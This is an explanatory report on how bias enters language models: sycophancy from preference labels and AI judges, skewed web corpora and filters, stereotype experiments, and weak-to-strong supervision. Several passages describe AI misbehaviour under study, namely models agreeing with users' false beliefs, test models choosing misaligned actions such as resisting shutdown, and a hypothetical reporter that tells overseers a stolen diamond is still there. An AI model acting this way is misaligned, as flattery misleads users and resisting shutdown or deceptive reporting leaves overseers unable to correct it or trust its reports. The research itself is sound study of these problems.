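Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in HH and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is close to the 60% in the worked example, but it includes many cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human labels do not favor flattery in general. They also warn that when a dataset contains many valid claims, its labels can favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself earns reward, much as may have happened with jargon.

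In the last row of the table, Chatbot Arena votes strongly favor agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's recruited annotators leaned slightly against it. Chatbot Arena's votes come from users judging answers to their own questions, so the difference fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and pairs of answers.

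AI judges can add a similar bias. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each set of instructions and on a matching set for the opposite value, then compared how often the trained models wrongly agreed with users.

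| Training steps | Extra wrongful agreement when the judge favors the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

An AI judge can grade as many answers as a developer will pay for, and in this case the bias in the model's behavior grew with each round of grading. The researchers had chosen values they expected to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

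Preference training may not be the source of most sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from three small models whose developers published versions from each training stage. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores before preference training, when they had learned only from general text and example answers, and after it.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
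|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers under pressure | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Siding with users' opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Excessive support in personal advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The example answers apparently had a larger effect, especially for personal advice, where they produced most of the increase over the original text-trained models. There were also 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference pairs.

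These results limit how much of the sycophancy can be blamed on preference labels, but they don't contradict the covariance formula, which predicts an increase only where the reward favors agreement. Preference training may still have contributed, because many of the example answers came from commercial models that had been through it and could have passed on some of the bias. Yang, Zehr and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. Unlike GPT-4o, none of the three models learned from live user ratings.

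### Penalizing agreement

When a developer cannot remove the bias from the labels, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose correcting the reward. On prompts with a false belief, the corrected reward is $r(y) - \kappa A(y)$, with

$$\kappa = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{E[e^{\beta r} \mid A = 1]}{E[e^{\beta r} \mid A = 0]}\right\}.$$

This is the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. It yields the policy closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among those that agree no more often than the starting model. In the worked example, κ is 0.4, which exactly cancels the reward gap. The trained model then agrees 50% of the time at any pressure.

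The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing. If the starting model already endorses half of users' false beliefs, as the results on small open models suggest it might, the corrected policy will still do so. The paper proposing the penalty does not test it, but cites an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

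Penalizing agreement also requires a reliable way to detect it during training. Users often imply their views instead of stating them, and it can be hard to tell a neutral answer from a soft endorsement. Suppose a starting model agrees half the time and a detector misses one in five of its agreeing answers. With κ at 0.4 and β at 5, the penalty limits detected agreement, but undetected agreement grows from 10% of all answers to 46%, and total agreement rises from 50% to 70%. The faulty verifiers described earlier did lasting damage in the same way.

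The developer must also know which beliefs are false, since penalizing all agreement would punish a model for accepting a valid correction. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) show in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that this risk is real. They gave models factual questions with a suggested answer that was correct half the time, and attributed the suggestion either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as a textbook.

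| Model | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts a trustworthy source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the good evidence. Instructions not to defer to the user reduced models' deference but also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 among the commercial models). A test that measures only deference to users would rate a model as improved even if it had just become less responsive to evidence in general.

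The same study casts some doubt on the idea that models agree in order to win approval. Models adopted the user's mistake about as often when they were told that an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. But a model could have learned from biased ratings to give users' claims too much weight regardless of who will read the answer.

### Sycophancy in current models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,300 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Placing a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. The effect was smaller when 32,000 tokens of other conversation separated the profile from the message. The profiles and messages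 were artificial, so the figures show how sensitive the models are, not how often they mislead real users. The results still support OpenAI's suspicion that memory can contribute to sycophancy.

Models rank differently for sycophancy depending on the test. Anthropic's own assessment of Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, yet Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions in the experiment above. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one sycophancy benchmark, cites earlier work that found scores change substantially when the user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion. The audit also notes that researchers usually have an AI judge score the answers without checking whether people would call the same answers sycophantic.

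## Web text as a sample of human language and opinion

The text used in pretraining, called the corpus, determines how probable each kind of answer is before annotators compare pairs of answers. In the sycophancy calculations, this starting probability strongly affected the outcome.

People put some of what they say and think online, a crawler (a program that follows links and copies pages) reaches some of those pages, and filters keep some of the copies. The resulting corpus is not a random sample of what people say and think. In Meng's terms, whether a text is included can correlate with its content.

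Suppose a group makes up a share $s$ of the people whose language or opinions a model should reflect. The odds that a page in the corpus comes from that group are

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{w_g}{w_o}\times\frac{c_g}{c_o}\times\frac{k_g}{k_o}.$$

Here $w$ is the number of pages written per person, $c$ the chance that the crawler copies a page and $k$ the chance that the filters keep it, for the group ($g$) and for everyone else ($o$). If the group is 10% of the population, writes half as much per person, and its pages are half as likely to be crawled and two thirds as likely to pass the filters, the odds fall from 1/9 to 1/54, and the group supplies 1.8% of the corpus. The formula does not include the number of pages crawled.

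### From speakers to crawled pages

Much of the text used for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that releases a new copy of part of the web almost every month. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion pages. It describes each crawl as a sample of the web and tries to make it representative.

The table compares three stages for seven languages. The speaker shares come from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). The estimates for the whole web come from *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online. The crawl figures for March 2026 come from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language models in 30 languages.

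| Language | Share of speakers worldwide | Estimated share of web pages | Share of Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 20.1% | 41.1% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 19.0% | 5.0% |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| French | 3.8% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| German | 1.6% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Japanese | 1.5% | 2.2% | 5.7% |

By these figures, the mix of languages on the web matches that of the world's speakers fairly well, and most of the distortion arises between the web and the crawl. But the middle column is an estimate, and other counts disagree with it. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) cites a July 2026 survey that found English on 49.6% of websites, which would mean that the crawler hardly favors English. OBDILCI's own figures for the million most visited sites put Chinese at only 2.8% and German at 6.9%, so a crawler that reaches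 popular sites more easily would produce part of the pattern. Language identification software probably also undercounts some languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

Some of the selection happens before crawling. About 80 million people speak Tagalog and about 370,000 speak Icelandic, yet the crawl contains nearly four times as many pages in Icelandic as in Tagalog, or roughly 800 times as many per speaker. Burkert and colleagues point out that people in the Philippines mostly use English online.

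In some languages, a few institutions write much of the available text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus, for pages from state media. These outlets supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 5.3% of the Arabic, compared with 0.2% of the Chinese. A model trained on the Uyghur pages learns the language partly from state media, and may also learn the opinions expressed there.

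Website owners also decide which crawlers to admit, usually through a file named robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but the major AI crawlers generally follow the file. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 news sites that a rating organization considers reliable with 710 that it considers sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reliable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figure for reliable sites was 23%.

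Between 40% and 50% of the reliable sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, while under 5% of the misinformation sites did. If the exact figures are 45% and 5%, the crawler is allowed on 2.7 reliable sites for each misinformation site, down from 4.7 without any blocking. These ratios count sites rather than pages. Developers can also license news articles or use copies made before the blocking, so the effect on any particular model is unknown.

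### What the filters keep

Raw crawls contain menus, spam and broken text, so developers filter them heavily. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) traced the effects of this filtering on C4, a corpus made from an April 2019 web crawl. The English part of that crawl had 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). General cleaning reduced it to 198 billion, and removing every document that contained a word on a blocklist of "bad" words reduced it to 156 billion.

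The blocklist removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the blocked documents were on average about three times as long as the rest. Longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues found that the list disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people.

They also estimated where the remaining pages were hosted. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of them. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many. A site's server can be in a different country from its writers, so these figures probably exaggerate the imbalance among writers.

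Other filters score a page by how closely it resembles text that developers consider good. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) concluded that one widely used filter of this kind favored writing by a narrow and powerful part of society. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages popular with Reddit users tend to give higher scores to text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

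*AboutMe* (2024) used site owners' descriptions of themselves to examine whose pages data filters keep. One filter raised the share of pages from sites about cleaning and similar services from 2.2% to 4.3%, while others changed each topic's share by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The table shows some of the results.

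| Corpus | Documents | Share classified as African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.03% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 395 million | 0.11% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |

FineWeb is about 6,000 times as large as OpenWebText but has the same share of documents containing African American Language. RefinedWeb and RedPajama are equally large, but RefinedWeb has 18 times as many such documents. RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, has the highest share, and FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, has the lowest. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on web pages in African American Language and mainstream English, and 13 were more likely to remove the pages in African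 American Language.

The classifier behind these figures makes many mistakes and can label lists of rappers' names as dialect. Native speakers confirmed the dialect in fewer than half of the documents they checked from C4. They judged 51% of the confirmed texts unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those seemed machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. Such text adds to the group's share of the corpus but misrepresents how its members write, which is closer to measurement bias than to selection bias.

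The right share isn't obvious. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Those users may want a model that understands their dialect without writing in it.

### What a scaling law measures

Developers justify larger corpora partly by scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. A common one is

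$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model and $D$ the number of training tokens. $L$ is the loss, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. $E$, $A$, $B$, α and β are constants fitted to the data. If β is 0.3, ten times as many tokens halve the last term.

Researchers measure $L$ on text that they kept out of training but took from the same source. Write $p$ for the probabilities of different texts in that source and $q$ for the model's probabilities. The loss then splits into two parts:

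$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy of the source}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The first part is the unpredictability of the text itself, which $E$ estimates. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source and the model. The terms with $N$ and $D$ describe how this divergence shrinks. When it reaches zero, the model reproduces the source exactly.

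Now let $t$ be the probabilities in the wider population that the model should represent. By the same algebra, the loss on text from that population is the entropy of $t$ plus $\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,q)$. As $q$ approaches $p$, the second term approaches $\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,p)$, which measures how much the source differs from the population. This difference does not depend on $N$ or $D$, and the scaling law has no term for it.

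For example, suppose half of the population holds an opinion but 60% of the relevant passages in the corpus express it. A fully trained model will express it 60% of the time. On text from the population, its loss at the point where the opinion appears is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.02$$

higher than that of a model that gives the correct 50%. On text from the corpus, the correct model is the one with the higher loss, also by about 0.02. Testing on more text from the same source would only make the preference for the biased model clearer. The difference is also tiny, and since most tokens have nothing to do with the opinion, it would barely affect the average loss.

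Loss on the wider population can still fall a lot as the corpus grows, because different people's writing shares most of its grammar, vocabulary and facts. But the loss levels off at a higher value than it would with representative text.

### When growth repeats the mixture

If a developer adds new text that makes up a share $g$ of the enlarged corpus, a group's share changes from $s$ to

$$(1-g)\,s + g\,s',$$

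where $s'$ is its share of the new text. When $s'$ equals $s$, nothing changes, however large $g$ is. If a group supplies 1% of a corpus and 20% of a new source, mixing in enough of that source to make up a tenth of the total raises the group to 2.9%.

Common Crawl's statistics include examples of both kinds of growth. The table gives the share of pages by type of web address for each of four years.

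| Year | .com and .net | European countries | Asian countries | African countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 76.5% | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 2018 | 54.5% | 25.8% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 48.9% | 28.2% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| 2026 | 45.0% | 29.7% | 8.9% | 0.6% |

The mixture of text in the crawls changed greatly between 2015 and 2018 but much less in the next eight years. The crawls from January to October 2026 contain more than 21 billion pages in total. Statistics through late 2024 show that successive crawls share little content, so most of these pages are new. A developer who combines many recent crawls therefore gets a lot of new text in nearly the same proportions.

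Growth in small languages is less steady. *Infini-News* (2026), a collection of 1.3 billion news articles from ten years of crawls, gained millions of English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian articles a month. Its smallest languages had volumes four to six orders of magnitude lower. For these languages, the crawler found one eligible publisher in some months and none in others, so one more publisher could change the mixture considerably.

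In late 2024, Common Crawl began asking speakers of languages other than English for web addresses to add to the list from which its crawler starts, to try to raise those languages' share of the crawl. Vaughan (2025), an engineer there, reported more than 4,700 addresses from 67 people. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the number contributed is small compared with the two billion pages in a crawl, and English still made up 40.6% of pages in July 2026.

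The choice of sources can affect the opinions in a corpus as well as its languages. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Of the words counted, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in the corpus's *New York Times* articles, and there was none in its Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model they tested also associated "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. Adding text in C4's existing proportions would preserve the gap, while adding more from either outlet would narrow it.

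### What scale adds for rare groups

If a dialect's share of a corpus stays constant, a larger corpus contains more documents in that dialect. At 0.03%, OpenWebText has about 2,700 documents classified as African American Language, and FineWeb has roughly 14 million. A model can learn much more about a dialect from 14 million documents than from 2,700, even if half of the 14 million are misclassified.

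Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. The disadvantage for rare languages also shrank with successive model releases, although the crawl's proportions have changed little in recent years. This may be because models benefit from the absolute amount of text in a language, but newer models also differ in size, training methods and probably in how developers weight their data.

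Once a model has learned each group's language well, a developer or user may be able to correct the mixture. If the corpus consists of groups with shares $w_g$, its probabilities are

$$p(x) = \sum_g w_g\,p(x \mid g).$$

Someone who wants a different mix of groups can keep each group's distribution $p(x \mid g)$ and change the weights, for instance by asking for a particular point of view in the prompt. More text improves the estimate of every $p(x \mid g)$, which matters most for the rarest groups. If filtering removes almost all of a group's text, reweighting can no longer recover that group.

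As with weighting annotators, each group's text in the corpus must be typical of the group. A model prompted for a Uyghur speaker's view may produce state news, and one prompted for African American Language may produce song lyrics. About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier had flagged as that dialect overlapped with song lyrics.

In Burkert and colleagues' grammar test, linguists wrote sentences around rules that people often break, such as the Finnish form for "to Thailand". The best model's judgments correlated at only 0.36 with the correct ones, and models accepted errors more often than they rejected correct sentences. The linguists had selected sentences that fooled at least two of five models, so the score exaggerates the weakness. Still, the test suggests that a model trained on what people write will learn common mistakes as normal usage. A larger corpus contains those mistakes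 at the same rate. Whether learning them counts as bias depends on whether the target is the official standard or everyday Finnish.

### Experiments on corpus size and bias

The best-known direct comparison is *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), which tested models trained to match images with text on either 400 million captioned web images (LAION-400M) or 2 billion (LAION-2B-en). The researchers gave the models portraits from a standard research collection and a list of labels that included "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

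| Result | 400 million images | 2 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "human being" | 0.186 | 0.094 |
| Average probability of "criminal", Black women | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Average probability of "criminal", Black men | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Black women's portraits with "criminal" as the top label | 21.2% | 41.3% |

These models had to divide their probability among the labels they were given, so the figures don't measure how often they would associate a face with crime in ordinary use. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a follow-up with 14 models. The larger dataset reduced the harmful labels in some of the smaller models, so adding data did not have a consistent effect.

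The two collections differed in content as well as size. According to the same review, a sample of captions from the larger collection contained a higher proportion of hateful text. The new mixture could therefore have caused the rise in harmful labels, and five times as much data with the old mixture might not have caused it.

Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can examine the same model repeatedly as it trains on more of its corpus. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models on pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. For example, one sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the other as full of diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher length-adjusted probability, so 50% means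 no overall preference.

In an early run of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the score on one test of 1,677 pairs was 46% before training, 54% after 5,000 steps and 58% after 20,000. In the main run, the steepest rise came within the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was learning to predict text well. The score stayed roughly level over the remaining 93%, which contained almost 14 times as much text.

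Yahia and colleagues also counted how often the words in each pair occur near each other in the corpus. The model tended to prefer stereotypes more strongly when they had stronger support in the corpus, even after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. This link appeared within 2,000 steps and then persisted, as one would expect if the model quickly learns the associations in its source and further text from that source repeats them. However, the link is a correlation, and the researchers did not edit the corpus to test it.

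Changing the random starting point and data order had little effect on overall bias. Across ten versions of a smaller model, the overall score had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points, but that category has only 72 pairs. If each pair were an independent coin toss, chance alone would typically spread ten results over about 18 points.

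The team then compared 25 models trained on different selections of web text. Most changes in the mixture had small and inconsistent effects. Five blends of two large corpora, from all of one to all of the other, scored between 61.0% and 63.5% on a second test, with no steady trend. Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the score on the first test by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. Removing Reddit brought gender bias closer to neutral but moved racial bias in opposite directions on the two tests. All these selections draw largely on the same web, so common stereotypes probably appear in all of them.

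Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret because the models differ in their later training as well as in scale. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that models with more parameters and training data endorsed stereotypes less when the test was explicit, with a score of only 0.03 at 405 billion parameters. Their implicit associations became stronger with scale and reached 0.72, so someone who used only the explicit test would wrongly conclude that scale had solved the problem. Later training may have taught the largest models to reject stereotypes openly without removing the associations.

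*StereoTales* (2026) compared ten languages across 23 models and found no significant correlation between the number of harmful stereotypes in generated text and a language's share of Common Crawl. Ten languages are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the people who rated harm all came from a pool in the United Kingdom, so they may have missed stereotypes that matter elsewhere.

### Text about AI

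Web text also includes science fiction, news and research papers about AI, much of which describes systems that deceive people or seek power. A model trained to predict such text might behave like those systems when its prompt identifies it as an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

All four models were trained on about 550 billion tokens of general text. For one model, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, over 9% of the main corpus, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. Two others received the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% machine-written documents, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose either badly or well.

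The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as resisting shutdown. The added documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these scenarios, but not to the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with related documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
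| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices even though it left the model with less unique text, about 454 billion tokens in the main stage instead of 500 billion. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to scenarios without related documents. In these runs, the content of a small part of the corpus mattered more than the amount of unique text. None of the runs added more ordinary web text, so the study doesn't directly measure the effect of adding it.

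The harmful effect of bad examples is less certain. The researchers tested each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that guessed or always picked the first option would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The model trained with added documents about misaligned AI chose it 51% and 40% of the time, which is little sign that it actively preferred misaligned actions. The unfiltered model's 45% may reflect confusion as much as anything it learned about AI from the web.

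All four models then went through the same training on example answers and preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added good examples. The model trained with added bad examples was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

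One percent of added text had a far larger effect here than most of the changes in Yahia and colleagues' 25 recipes, probably because the added documents dealt directly with the tested behavior, with about 2,800 for each related scenario. Swapping one general web corpus for another slightly changes the text on many topics and may leave a specific association almost intact.

The added documents also made the corpus less representative of human writing about AI. This would increase the bias if the target were an accurate picture of what people write, but Tice and colleagues' target was how an AI assistant should act, and the web is a poor sample of that.

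Developers may not need to repeat all of pretraining to use this method, because adding the documents only during the final tenth of pretraining achieved most of the benefit. In the study's main runs, average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

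## Strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

Pretraining can give a model more knowledge of a task than the people who label its answers have. Their labels may then only need to specify the task, and the model could use its own knowledge to do it without repeating their mistakes. If this works, systematic error in labels should matter less as models improve.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

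Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. This weak supervisor first trained on correct labels for a task, then labeled new examples. A much larger pretrained model, the student, trained on those labels, errors included. Another copy of the large model trained on correct labels, to give a ceiling. The result is the performance gap recovered:

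$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

In one image-recognition test, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 42%. The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

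| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | falls |
| Reward modeling on ChatGPT preference pairs | about 10%, almost never over 20% | no clear improvement |

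Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but recovery was weakest for reward modeling, the task closest to alignment feedback. Burns and colleagues leave the reason open. The labels treated as correct for that task were also human annotators' choices, so any bias those annotators shared was scored as correct.

One change to the training method added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it helped little or did harm on some tasks. For reward modeling, first training the student to predict the text of the answers, without any preference labels, raised recovery by 10 to 20 points.

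### Why a student can beat its labels

The large models seem to have represented many of the right answers already. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on correct labels. The probe was 72% accurate on the original models and 78% accurate on models that had first trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels, despite their errors, therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations.

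Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which errors a simple kind of student inherits. Let $f$ be the correct answers and $g = f + e$ the supervisor's labels, with error $e$. The student can represent only some functions, which form a linear space, and with unlimited labels it settles on the one closest to $g$. Split $f$ and $e$ into a part inside that space and a part perpendicular to it. The student learns $f_{\text{in}} + e_{\text{in}}$, so by Pythagoras the mean squared errors are

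$$\text{student: } \|f_{\text{out}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2, \qquad \text{supervisor: } \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2.$$

The student filters out errors that it cannot represent and inherits the rest, $e_{\text{in}}$, in full. More labels bring the student closer to this result but do not reduce $e_{\text{in}}$. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

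If the student can represent the correct answers, $f_{\text{out}}$ is zero and the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$. This quantity, known as the misfit, is also the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and its labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a more general form of this result and notes that it often depends on the same assumption. Without that assumption, a student may disagree with its labels because it cannot represent the correct answers.

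On this account, greater capacity can hurt, because a student able to represent everything its supervisor might say would inherit every error. Training helps more when the two models make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the student gains more from this kind of training when it is less similar to its supervisor. It also found that models' mistakes become more correlated as their capabilities improve, so the benefit could shrink when one advanced model supervises another.

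### The argument that models learn the rater's errors

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He concludes that the explanation that best predicts people's answers will also predict "the systematic errors in our responses". A model that learns human feedback faithfully will therefore learn these errors too. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently powerful system that maximized such ratings to kill the people who give them.

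The first part of this argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a model already knows the correct answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, and a labeler gets 10% of them wrong. There are two ways to account for the labels. "The correct answer, with exceptions" needs a record of which labels are exceptions, and by a standard formula from information theory this takes about 0.47 bits per label. "Whatever the labeler would say" needs a description of the labeler's errors, which takes a fixed number of bits, $K$, however many labels there are. The second account is shorter once

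$$0.47\,n > K.$$

If the errors follow a simple rule, such as "wrong on the longest prompts", $K$ might be 20 bits, and 43 labels are enough to favor predicting the labeler. If the errors are intricate and $K$ is 20,000 bits, it takes about 43,000 labels. If they are purely random, no rule is shorter than the list of exceptions, and the best account still includes the correct answers at any $n$. More accurate labels only delay the switch. With 1% errors, listing the exceptions takes only 0.08 bits per label, and a 20,000-bit rule becomes shorter than the list after about 250,000 labels.

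Neural networks do not search for the shortest description, so these figures only illustrate the argument. Still, they suggest why experiments with small models as supervisors may be too optimistic. A student is unlikely to have learned how a particular small model errs, so $K$ is large. But it was trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may already predict human judgments well, which makes $K$ small for human labelers. Burns and colleagues name this difference as one of two main weaknesses of their analogy. The other is that many of their tasks probably appeared in some form in the pretraining text, which makes the right answers easier to elicit.

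*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar failure with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security camera will show, and people train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could learn to answer from the AI's own information about the vault (the "direct translator") or to give the answer a person watching the video would give (the "human simulator"). If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator answers that the diamond is still there.

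Even a single mistake in the labels makes the human simulator fit them better, because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside, since the problem exists even when every label is correct. If people label only cases they fully understand, both reporters give identical answers on those cases, so no number of such labels can separate them. The reporter that training produces then depends on which is easier for the network to learn. Yudkowsky puts more emphasis on errors in the data, though Christiano and colleagues regard the underlying problem as the same.

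Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to chess puzzles that are easy for humans. This is a partial test of training only on cases that people can judge reliably. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Copying of random and systematic errors

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error while keeping the labels equally accurate. They trained simple classifiers on one model's internal features for a set of science questions. When the supervisor used only some of the student's features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly.

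| Source of the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A supervisor that the student can reproduce exactly | little better than the supervisor |
| Correct answers with random flips, equally accurate | much more accurate than its labels |
| The reproducible supervisor, with random flips added | close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips |

In the last case, about 13,000 labels were enough to remove most of the effect of the random flips, but the supervisor's own errors remained.

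The researchers also made copying trivial for language models by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt, stated as someone's opinion. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to 5% with the confidence term in the loss. This is an extreme case, but a user who states a view in a prompt also gives the model an easy way to predict which answer they will like.

In the ordinary experiments, however, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did. Under the pessimistic argument, larger students should copy more of these errors if they can easily imitate their labelers. The result is still consistent with that argument if a small model's errors are hard for a larger one to learn.

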